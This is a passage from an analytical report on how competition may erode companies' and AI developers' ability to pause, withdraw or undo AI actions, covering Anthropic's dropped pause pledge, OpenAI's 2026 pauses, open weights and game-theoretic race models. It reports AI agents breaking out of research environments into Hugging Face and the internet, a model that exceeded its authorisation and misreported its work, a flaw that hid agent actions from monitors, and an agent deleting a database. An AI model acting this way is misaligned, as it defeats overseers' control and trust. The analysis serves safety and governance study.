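A similar problem can arise when a company resets the agent itself. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and then makes a mistake, so the company resets the agent to its state before the payment. The agent no longer has a record of paying and may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence that keeps a separate record of irreversible effects so that an agent does not repeat them after a reset.

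A company can postpone some outside effects instead of trying to reverse them. If it holds each of an agent's e-mails to customers for 10 minutes before sending it, anyone who notices a mistake in that time can delete the e-mail. Railway's 48-hour delay works the same way, as did the waiting period that kept The DAO's stolen ether in place. The agent can do other work while an e-mail is held.

The delay causes problems when the recipient needs to act quickly. A customer will rarely mind receiving an invoice 10 minutes late, but a warning that a service is failing may be useless after that long. The company must either pay someone to check urgent messages immediately or accept that it will sometimes have to apologise for a mistake.

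## AI developers' power to pause or withdraw a model

The developer of an AI model has far more power to stop it than a company that uses it as an agent. The developer can stop training its next model, decide not to release a finished one, or switch off a released one for every customer at once. Each of these costs money and gives rivals a chance to catch up or pull ahead. If the erosion argument is right, competition should push developers first to withdraw their promises to stop, and then to stop less often.

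### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy implicitly required Anthropic to pause training if its models grew more powerful faster than it could put the necessary safeguards in place. A revision in October 2024 kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

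This commitment was unusual because Anthropic promised to stop, whereas the driver who throws out the steering wheel makes himself unable to. One participant in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the LessWrong web forum, recalled that Anthropic employees had described the policy more than a dozen times as binding them to the mast. The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

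Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation.

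Anthropic has said more plainly than most developers that competition led it to weaken a safeguard. But it acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused and reckless rivals took over, had not yet arisen, so it was acting on a forecast that suited its commercial interests.

The new policy contains three narrower promises, which depend on what competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic provisionally defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

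| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
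| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest. The first promise also becomes less useful as the lead shrinks. A developer three months ahead can spend two months on safety work and still be in front, but one two weeks ahead cannot. The second promise depends on strong evidence about every competitor. If two developers make that promise and each waits for proof that the other has acted, neither may act.

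GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, points out that Anthropic did not lower its existing protections. The company moved some future ones, including a demanding standard for preventing theft of its models, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of non-binding safety goals. GovAI's first reaction was still "rather negative". By July the policy had reached version 3.4, and the contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still lists an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

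The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some critics concluded no developer's safety promises were worth anything, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot. Anthropic's pledge was a weak commitment, however sincerely the company made it. Unlike Schelling's house buyer, Anthropic had staked little beyond its reputation, and its own board could change the policy.

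But withdrawing the promise did not remove the power to pause, because a developer can stop a training run whether or not it has promised to.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used that power repeatedly in the second half of 2026. In July, agents it was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on any task where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later provided a more limited and secure way to run code, and assessed each task before letting it resume.

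In August OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. The company shifted resources towards safety at the same time (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). A second pause followed in September, and OpenAI then scrapped a planned release.

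| | Trigger | What OpenAI stopped | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | The Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
| September | A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Both resumed on 1 October, without internet access |
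| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not keep to its instructions well enough | The model's public release | Permanently | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

The dates of the September pause come from ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the shelved model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. These are safety failings, but few businesses want to pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so OpenAI may have given up less by shelving the model than it seems.

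OpenAI also changed how it decides when to stop. Software now inspects a model's internal activity while the model works and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If a serious breach seems likely and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Knight Capital had no rule that told staff to stop when they were uncertain.

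If each step takes the full 30 minutes, an agent can keep acting for an hour. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed nine seconds. The procedure is too slow to prevent an attack like that, though it can end a longer one, so OpenAI must also restrict what its models can access. Monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. One was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in February without realising it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. They have now released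 one, so the pause also made other companies' software safer.

A pause also depends on people noticing that something is wrong. In October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that an earlier review had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its safeguards for released products, but the evaluators had not verified this.

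Stopping could become more disruptive as developers rely more on their own models. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026. A developer in that position can still pause a training run without much disruption. But if it also has to stop using its best models internally, as OpenAI did, most of its programming may slow down, possibly including the repairs it needs to resume. OpenAI needed AI agents to test its defences during the pause, so it could hardly have stopped using them altogether.

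### Did pausing cost OpenAI its position?

OpenAI acknowledged that the new security requirements had caused significant costs and delays to its research. The effect on its products is harder to see. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing the August pause, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called it the world's most intelligent model. Much of the work on Astra must have been done before August, so its release does not show that the pause was harmless. A delay to research in August might affect only models released months later.

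Shelving the release did make customers wait. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Customers instead got GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks later, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out.

OpenAI reported that its later model was still ahead. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, at about 5 percent of the estimated cost per task. It also scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, which suggests that the September model was already about level with Fable 5.2. However, OpenAI chose which results to publish, and the scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are not strictly comparable. Astra's score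 covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a different model had taken over.

Investors may have responded less favorably to the pauses. Bloomberg reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By mid-November the valuation was $1.25 trillion, and OpenAI had put off selling shares to the public until 2027. The pauses could have contributed to both changes, but so could many other things, including the price investors expected to pay for Anthropic.

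A US government order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from 12 June to 1 July. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), the company's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of the year, with $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $16.96 billion in the third, which leaves $4.72 billion for the first. Revenue grew by 145 percent in the second quarter, which included almost the whole suspension, and by 47 percent in the third, when the models were available again.

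The suspension may still have done some damage. The models had launched only days earlier, so few customers can have depended on them. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter averaged about $127 million a day, or $2.4 billion over 19 days. If the two models would have brought in a tenth of that, the suspension cost about $240 million, which is 2 percent of the quarter's revenue and too little to stand out in such rapid growth. Any customers who switched to Anthropic's older models would have reduced the loss.

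Anthropic's slowdown in the third quarter seems to have had other causes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company also returned to an operating loss. The blogger thezvi, discussing the company's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI that quarter because customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and because Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that people use such services less in the summer. If he is right, OpenAI gained on a major rival in the same quarter that it paused twice.

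The evidence does not show whether pausing harms a developer, partly because no leading developer provides a clean comparison. In late June, while Fable 5 was unavailable, OpenAI was complying with a government request to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners. The figures are also of uneven quality, since quarterly results in a prospectus are usually unaudited and OpenAI, as a private company, does not have to publish any. Most importantly, the pauses were short. A developer can make up 11 lost days with more computers or longer hours, but it may not be able to make up six months, which is closer to what Anthropic's original pledge might have required.

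### Hosted models and open weights

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because customers use it by sending requests to computers that Anthropic controls. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot take back these copies. Whoever runs a copy can still switch it off, but nobody can switch off every copy.

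The Fable 5 case shows why some customters might prefer this. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards. The US Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the workarounds simple and said other public models had similar ones, but it switched both models off for all customers. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) notes that neither side described the technical changes that ended the dispute.

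A foreign company whose product ran on Fable 5 had done nothing wrong and could not appeal. If it had used downloaded weights instead, the same order could not have disabled them. Downloaded weights give companies the same trust advantage that final payments give merchants. Scientists who need to repeat an experiment on exactly the same model have a similar reason to want their own copy, as do organisations that must not send private data to an outside company.

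The value of permanence depends on how easily a customer can switch models. Suppose a firm earns $10,000 a day from a product that uses a hosted model, and would earn 3 percent less with a slightly weaker open one. Using the open model would cost it $109,500 a year. If the hosted model disappears for 19 days and the firm has no replacement, it loses $190,000. The open model is therefore the better choice only if the yearly chance of such a suspension is above about 58 percent. If the firm can move to another hosted model within two days, it loses only $20,000, and the risk of suspension alone would not justify the weaker model even if one suspension were certain every year. Permanence matters most to customers who cannot replace a model quickly, or who would lose access to all American models at once.

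Critics of the order argued that it gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up. But three weeks is a short time to rebuild a product around a different model, so any shift to those models may have come later or affected only new projects. Fear of another suspension has not driven Anthropic's customers away. At the end of September, more than 11,900 of them had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Large companies evidently accept a supplier that can switch off its product, at least while the product is good enough.

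The main objection to open weights is that a mistake is permanent. If someone finds a way around the safeguards of a hosted model, its developer can withdraw the model or change it for everybody. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but people who want the flawed one can keep it. They can also train the safeguards out of their own copies.

In July 2025, OpenAI was preparing to release its first open model in years. Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek report, describes how Sam Altman, the chief executive, postponed the release indefinitely for more safety tests because nobody can recall weights once they are out. On the same day, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a competing open model that did better than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several programming tests. OpenAI still waited, and published its open models that August.

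In this case a developer became more careful because it could not undo the release. A developer that will bear some of the blame for a mistake has a reason to slow down before losing the power to correct it, whereas in the erosion argument, irreversible action is the fast option. A hosted model is easier to release early because the developer can repair or withdraw it later.

### Proposals to slow down together

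If a developer fears that pausing alone will only help its rivals, the obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down. Semafor reports that early in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. After that summer's security incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI each said it would make sense to pace development.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that independent evaluators work inside the leading developers, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators.

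A company can adopt evaluators without falling behind. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus makes clear that the company will do this alone but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Anthropic also tells investors in the prospectus that it must "close the loop", by having its AI systems improve their successors, or lose to its rivals. A firm can consistently hold both positions, racing while hoping for a rule that would let everyone stop. But if every developer takes the same view, somebody outside the industry has to make that rule.

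Investors could make it harder for a developer to pause first, although Anthropic has limited their power. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) states that a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest will generally elect a majority of the board. New shareholders therefore could not vote to end a pause or force the founders to begin one.

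Anthropic's policy describes a possible common rule. Independent bodies would decide which developers had to make a case that their models were safe, and whether that case was good enough. Governments would enforce this through regulation and align their standards of evidence, so that no country attracted developers by requiring less. Until then, auditors and standards organisations could review the cases voluntarily. The policy does not specify how much evidence would be enough, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what a good assessment is.

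Outsiders would also have to check that a developer had slowed down. Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's pauses comes from OpenAI. A rival deciding whether to slow down in return would want to know that the developer wasn't continuing training elsewhere in the company, and an evaluator working inside the developer could check. With such access, METR and Redwood found serious flaws, but they had to rely on OpenAI's account of the repairs.

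The US government showed in June that it can stop a leading American developer, but it acted case by case. Gold writes that the episode exposed the lack of a consistent framework for regulating AI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the return of Fable 5 as a way to strengthen America's lead, which is a reason to approve models quickly. OpenAI complied with the request to limit GPT-5.6 but said this kind of government control over access should not become the long-term default.

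An American rule would also not cover every competitor. The Commerce Department could stop Fable 5 because an American company was hosting it. The department can't do the same to a Chinese developer's model, or to weights that people have already downloaded. If only American companies slowed down, less careful developers would set the pace, which is the same problem Anthropic describes facing alone.

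## Whether irreversible delegation spreads when rivals compete over time

The fear that careless developers will set the pace is a prediction about how a whole field will behave over many years. Simple population models can show which facts the prediction depends on, but someone still has to measure them.

### Committed and flexible parties in one population

Suppose many parties meet in random pairs and play chicken with the payoffs given earlier. Committed parties always hold, so they get 4 against a flexible party and −6 against each other. Flexible parties get 0 when they yield to a committed party and 2 when they split the prize with each other. The type that earns more on average becomes more common, because it grows faster or others copy it.

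The average payoffs are the same as in a single game, except that the share of committed parties replaces the chance that the rival holds. When 10 percent are committed, a committed party averages 3 and a flexible one 1.8, so commitment spreads. When half are committed, the averages are −1 and 1, so commitment becomes less common. The committed share settles at one quarter. Biologists call this the hawk–dove game. John Maynard Smith and George Price used a game of this kind in 1973 to explain why animals of the same species rarely fight to the death.

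The committed share settles at 2/(2 − c), where c is the payoff from a crash and is zero or negative, so the share is smaller when a crash is worse.

| Payoff from a crash | Committed share | Meetings that end in a crash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −98 | 2% | 0.04% | 1.96 |
| −6 | 25% | 6% | 1.5 |
| −1 | 67% | 44% | 0.67 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Commitment takes over entirely only if a crash is no worse than yielding. Otherwise both types persist. The last column shows that milder crashes leave everybody worse off. When the loss from a crash is 1 instead of 6, so many more parties commit that the average payoff falls by more than half. If nobody committed, everyone would get 2.

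The model assumes that nobody can refuse a meeting. If flexible parties could find each other and deal only among themselves, committed parties would meet only each other, crash, and soon become rare.

### Whether rivals can see who is committed

Flexible parties in this model yield to everyone, so it makes no difference whether they recognise a committed party. A driver could earn the same payoffs by always holding while keeping the brakes. The model therefore explains how common it is to hold, but not why anyone would remove the brakes. Explaining that requires rivals who behave differently towards a driver who has removed them.

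In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a method for studying this, now called the indirect evolutionary approach. People in such models act on their preferences, but their material success determines which preferences spread. Someone who hates unfair offers may lose out by rejecting one and still do better over time, because others know about this dislike and offer more.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved in *What to maximize if you must* that a party benefits from some degree of bias in almost every game and for almost every family of biases. Selection that rewards higher payoffs will therefore not remove such bias.

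In the factory example, with demand fixed at 12, two firms that both wait each produce 4 units and earn 16. Suppose firm A's managers like market share for its own sake and act as if each unit brought in 1 more than it does. A then produces 4.67 units. If B kept producing 4, A would earn only 15.56. But B knows how A's managers behave and cuts its output to 3.67, which raises A's earnings to 17.11. A bias of 3 per unit would earn A 18, as much as fixing its output irrevocably. A predictable character can therefore be as profitable as a binding commitment, and the managers keep the power to stop.

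The gain disappears when B's managers acquire a similar bias. Selection then pushes both firms towards a bias of 2.4 per unit, where each earns 11.52 instead of 16.

All this depends on rivals seeing what kind of party they face. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) showed in *Evolution of Preferences* that when they cannot, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own action. In that case, irrevocability that rivals cannot see brings no advantage of its own. Competition may still favour firms that behave aggressively, but it gives them no reason to delete the override.

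Dekel and colleagues also found that when everyone can see everyone's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. A population in which 6 percent of meetings end in a crash is inefficient, so it would not be stable in their model. Their model allows types that the two-type model leaves out, such as a party that shares with flexible parties but refuses to yield to committed ones. If a share r of the population is of this type and the rest are flexible, a committed newcomer averages 4 − 10r and everyone else averages 2, so the newcomer does worse than the others when r is more than one fifth.

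However, a refuser loses 6 in each meeting with a committed party, while an ordinary flexible party loses nothing and gets the same protection. When there are no committed parties, the two types do equally well, so refusers can dwindle by chance until commitment is advantageous again.

In most real cases, rivals can observe each other's preferences only imperfectly. Dekel and colleagues found that even a small chance of perfectly observing a rival's preferences can upset outcomes that would be stable if nobody could observe them at all. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that signals carrying almost no information do not have this effect, however often they arrive. For AI systems, an occasional thorough inspection may therefore matter more than frequent company announcements.

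These results also depend on the assumption that agents always play an equilibrium of the game as their own preferences define it. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, object that this artificially limits the strategies agents can use. AI agents might follow quite different rules.

### Faster growth and the risk of ruin

Speed has no built-in ceiling like the one in the chicken game, so a growth model suits it better. Suppose firms without human checks grow by 10 percent a period, and firms with checks by 8 percent because checking takes time and staff. After 50 periods, an unchecked firm is 2.5 times as large as a checked firm of the same initial size. If each kind began with half the market, unchecked firms now have 71 percent of it. If nothing else changed, they would reach 99 percent after about 250 periods, which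 is more than 60 years if a period is a quarter.

If each unchecked firm also has a 2 percent chance per period of being destroyed by a mistake, the average growth of unchecked firms falls to 7.8 percent, slightly below that of checked firms. Out of 100 unchecked firms, about 36 survive for 50 periods. Each survivor is then 2.5 times as large as a checked firm, but together the 36 are only 91 percent as large as 100 checked firms. Unchecked firms grow faster on average only if the chance of ruin is below about 1.8 percent per period.

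At the end of those 50 periods, a manager would see that the largest firms had all dropped their checks. The 64 failures would be gone, and perhaps forgotten. If managers copy the most successful firms they can see, dropping checks can spread even though it loses on average.

The model also assumes that firms fail independently. If all the unchecked firms use the same AI model, one flaw may ruin them together. In that case, there is a 36 percent chance that all 100 survive and a 64 percent chance that none do. Until the flaw appears, there are no failed firms to learn from.

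The risk of ruin restrains unchecked firms only if they bear the loss themselves. If the same mistake destroys an equal amount of other people's property and the firm pays nothing, the firm keeps growing at 10 percent. Competition then rewards operating unchecked, however much harm it does. As with companies that run AI agents, the outcome depends on how much of the loss the firm bears. In this example, the unchecked firm would have to bear about 91 percent of the damage to lose its advantage.

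### The argument from natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies Darwinian reasoning to AI systems. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions because companies will adapt them to different tasks, developers will base new versions on old ones, and users will adopt some more widely than others.

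He then asks which traits would spread. In one of his examples, one AI system is easy to switch off and another is so entangled in daily operations that it is hard to switch off. People are more likely to switch off the first, so the second is more likely to survive. He expects oversight to disappear in a similar way. People check an AI system's work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the firm removes the check to save money.

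*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* cites the history of AI as evidence that competition has already eroded safety. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself by playing millions of games and became stronger, but its decisions were harder to explain. Language models later acquired abilities their developers had not planned. This history shows developers giving up transparency for performance. It is weak evidence about whether they also gave up the power to stop a system, since an operator can switch off an opaque program as easily as a transparent one.

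The three conditions establish that some traits will spread, but not that resistance to being stopped will be one of them. According to the Price equation, when offspring closely resemble their parents, a trait's share changes by the covariance between having the trait and growing, divided by average growth. In the example above, without any risk of ruin, the share of unchecked firms rises from 50 to 50.46 percent in one period because checks slow firms down. If customers preferred systems with a reliable stop button, and those systems grew faster as a result, the covariance would change sign and stop buttons would spread instead. In a small case of this kind, Railway added a deletion delay after one of its customers lost a database.

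Developers also choose what to copy, more like breeders than a natural environment, but that may not be enough. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and two co-authors, human control over the choice weakens with each generation if AI systems help build their successors and make them harder for people to understand. AI systems could then extend their influence in ways that people cannot reverse.

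### The argument from gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that, even if AI systems do not resist control, firms that keep strict human oversight will probably lose to firms that hand over more decisions. They expect AI to eventually make better and faster choices about investment, supplies and markets. AI labour is also easy to copy, whereas training a person takes years. States face similar pressure, since a country that relies on people for defence or economic planning may fall behind one that gives AI more power.

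Three parts of their argument go beyond the growth model. Firms that expect to automate a task stop training people to do it, so the skills needed to take back control may disappear before the automation is complete. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, and so weaken the rules that might have restrained them. Governments have treated their citizens fairly well partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies needs its citizens less, as some oil-rich states already do.

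Much of this concerns approval and participation rather than the power to reverse a particular action. A firm could stop approving its AI system's decisions and still be able to roll them back, just as share traders stopped approving each order but exchanges can still cancel trades. But the ability to roll back decisions is of little use if nobody left in the firm can tell that something has gone wrong. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe could make the power to undo decisions useless, without anyone removing it, by weakening people's skills and political influence.

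Their paper argues from incentives and historical parallels and does not measure how fast oversight is disappearing. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of several gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption matters because, in the growth model, an advantage of two percentage points transforms a market only if it lasts through hundreds of periods, and an accident, a new law or a technical plateau could end it sooner.

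### Models of a race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of competition between AI developers. Each team starts with some capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, giving up that much capability. The team with the most capability left wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, everyone suffers a disaster. Teams also differ in enmity, from 0 for a team that does not mind who wins to 1 for a team that finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

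Suppose two teams know each other's capability and one leads by 0.2. With enmity at 1, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.2, because if it were any more careful, the other team could drop its own precautions and overtake. The chance of disaster is then 80 percent. With enmity at 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4, because the trailing team would rather lose to a fairly safe rival than win with a very unsafe AI. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Anthropic's 2026 policy is similar in that one of its promises to delay lasts only while the company has a significant lead.

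More teams make the race more dangerous. Suppose enmity is 1, capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each team then chooses a safety level of 0.5 if there are two teams and 0.2 if there are five.

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information also increases the danger. If both teams learn each other's capabilities as well as their own before choosing how safely to proceed, the average safety level falls from a half to a third, because teams that discover they are almost equally capable take almost no precautions.

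The model has a single prize and a single winner, and the teams choose once. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and two co-authors, examines a longer race. Its developers advance in rounds and copy strategies that succeed. Skipping precautions makes them faster but risks a setback that wipes out their gains. When the prize is close, developers who ignore safety tend to win, but this harms the developers as a group only within a range of risk. If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast and the prize is much larger than other costs, that range runs from about a 33 percent to a 78 percent chance of a setback. Above it, developers take precautions without a rule, and below it, the faster progress is worth the risk to them. The calculation counts only the developers' own gains and losses, so harm to the public would justify a rule at much lower levels of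 risk.

Han and his co-authors found that developers can be too cautious for the common good when the prize is a long way off, so a rule that helps at one stage of a race may do harm at another.

Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, review the models published since and identify two gaps. Most assume the winner takes nearly everything, although open and proprietary AI models already coexist and serve different customers. Most also leave out users, whose trust may decide whether a risky developer gains anything by being first.

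Han and colleagues add that many of the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and their immediate users. If so, ruin would partly limit the spread of irreversible delegation, as it does in the growth model. The incidents of 2026 are mixed evidence for this. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company, Hugging Face, but OpenAI then paused its own training at considerable cost.

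### Over-automation and the spread of delegation

A firm can also harm its rivals by automating even when no accident occurs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI when those workers are also the industry's customers. Each firm keeps all the savings from a layoff but bears only part of the lost sales.

In one of their numerical examples, rescaled here, a task costs 10 with a worker and 3 with AI, so automating it saves 7. The displaced worker loses 70 percent of their income and would have spent half of that loss on the industry's products, so the industry loses 3.5 in sales. With seven equal firms, the one that automates bears only 0.5 of that. The cost of fitting AI into each additional task rises steadily from 0 for the first to 10 for the last. Each firm therefore keeps automating until that cost reaches 6.5, when it has automated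 65 percent of its tasks. The firms' combined profit would be highest if each stopped at 35 percent.

Every firm can foresee this and still has no reason to hold back. More competitors make the problem worse, because each bears a smaller share of the lost sales. AI that produces more per task also makes it worse, because each firm automates to win customers from the others, but none gains any when they all do it.

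The model is about jobs, not recall, and its conclusion depends on displaced workers staying poorer. If they found better-paid work, firms would automate too little. The model is relevant to undo capacity because human reviewers are also a cost, and a firm that removes them may harm the whole industry, for instance by damaging public trust, while bearing only a fraction of the loss. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also describe automation as largely irreversible because the money spent on it is sunk, so a firm that punished a rival for automating could not reverse the automation.

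Experiments on delegation are more favourable to commitment. In the collective-risk dilemma that Han and colleagues discuss, group members must together contribute enough to reach a target or risk losing what they have left. Groups succeeded significantly more often when members chose or programmed a software agent to play for them. Han and colleagues interpret delegation as a behavioural commitment, because delegating players could not abandon a plan out of annoyance at what others had done. In an evolutionary model, choosing a ready-made agent was the most beneficial option in the long run.

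In a later experiment, participants who could revise their agents' programs still aimed for the target and reacted less to a bad first round than people playing without agents. The benefit therefore did not depend on permanently removing human control.

Although delegation succeeded in the earlier experiment, most participants said they would prefer to play for themselves, perhaps because individual earnings were so unequal. Other experiments that Han and colleagues review found that people behave more dishonestly when they can delegate to a machine, and that they exploit machines they expect to cooperate. Delegation may therefore spread easily when it helps individuals cheat but fail to spread when it helps groups.

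### Commitment races

The population models let parties commit before they meet but don't cover how they choose when to commit. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that the hurry to commit first may leave parties no time to think it through. Thinking can even be a disadvantage, because a party that studies its rival and finds it already committed has a good reason to give in, but would have stood firm if it hadn't looked. Parties that rush for this reason may bind themselves to plans they would have rejected after more thought.

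The usual reply is that commitments can be conditional. Suppose a party commits to hold against anyone flexible but to toss a coin against anyone with the same policy. It still gets 4 against a flexible rival. When two such parties meet, one gets 4 and the other 0, so each averages 2 and nobody crashes. This policy does better than plain flexibility whatever the mix of the two, so it spreads until everyone has it and averages 2. Early adopters gain, and later ones end up no worse off than if nobody had committed.

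Two such parties must be able to recognise each other, which brings back the difficulty of reading an opaque AI system. They also need a policy for rivals that are bound unconditionally. If they yield to these rivals, unconditional commitment becomes advantageous again and its share of the population settles at a quarter. If they hold firm, they keep unconditional commitment out but must accept some crashes.

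Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied another way to avoid the damage, which they call a safe Pareto improvement. Two owners who send agents to bargain for them can change the agents' instructions in advance so that neither owner ends up worse off and at least one may be better off. For example, the owners might agree that their agents will respond to deadlock with a harmless substitute for the threatened crash. The agents must bargain exactly as if the threat were real, since otherwise they would make bolder demands.

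The substitute can only help in a single contest, but it may not help in a population, because selection depends on the payoffs parties actually receive. Suppose the substitute reduces the loss from a crash from 6 to 1 while a quarter of the population is committed. Committed parties then average 2.75 and flexible ones still average 1.5, so commitment spreads until it reaches two thirds of the population and the average payoff has fallen to 0.67. To prevent this, the owners would have to agree on a substitute that also removed the reward for being committed, as the coin toss does.

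### What liability, common rules and verification change

| Remedy | What it changes in the models | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The loss a party bears from a crash or accident | Damage larger than the party can pay |
| Common rules | The gain from committing or skipping checks | Rivals outside the rule |
| Verification | What parties know about each other | It can support threats as well as agreements |

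Liability changes the payoffs directly. In the chicken game, a penalty of 8 for each party in a crash cuts the committed share from 25 to 12.5 percent. A tax can do the same for harm that firms cause gradually. In the automation example, a tax of 3 on each automated task makes every firm stop at 35 percent, because each automated task costs its rivals 3 in lost sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare this with a tax on profits, which doesn't change how much a firm automates because it takes the same proportion whatever the firm does. The same reasoning applies to undo capacity, where a charge will change decisions only if it depends on the risky practice or the harm.

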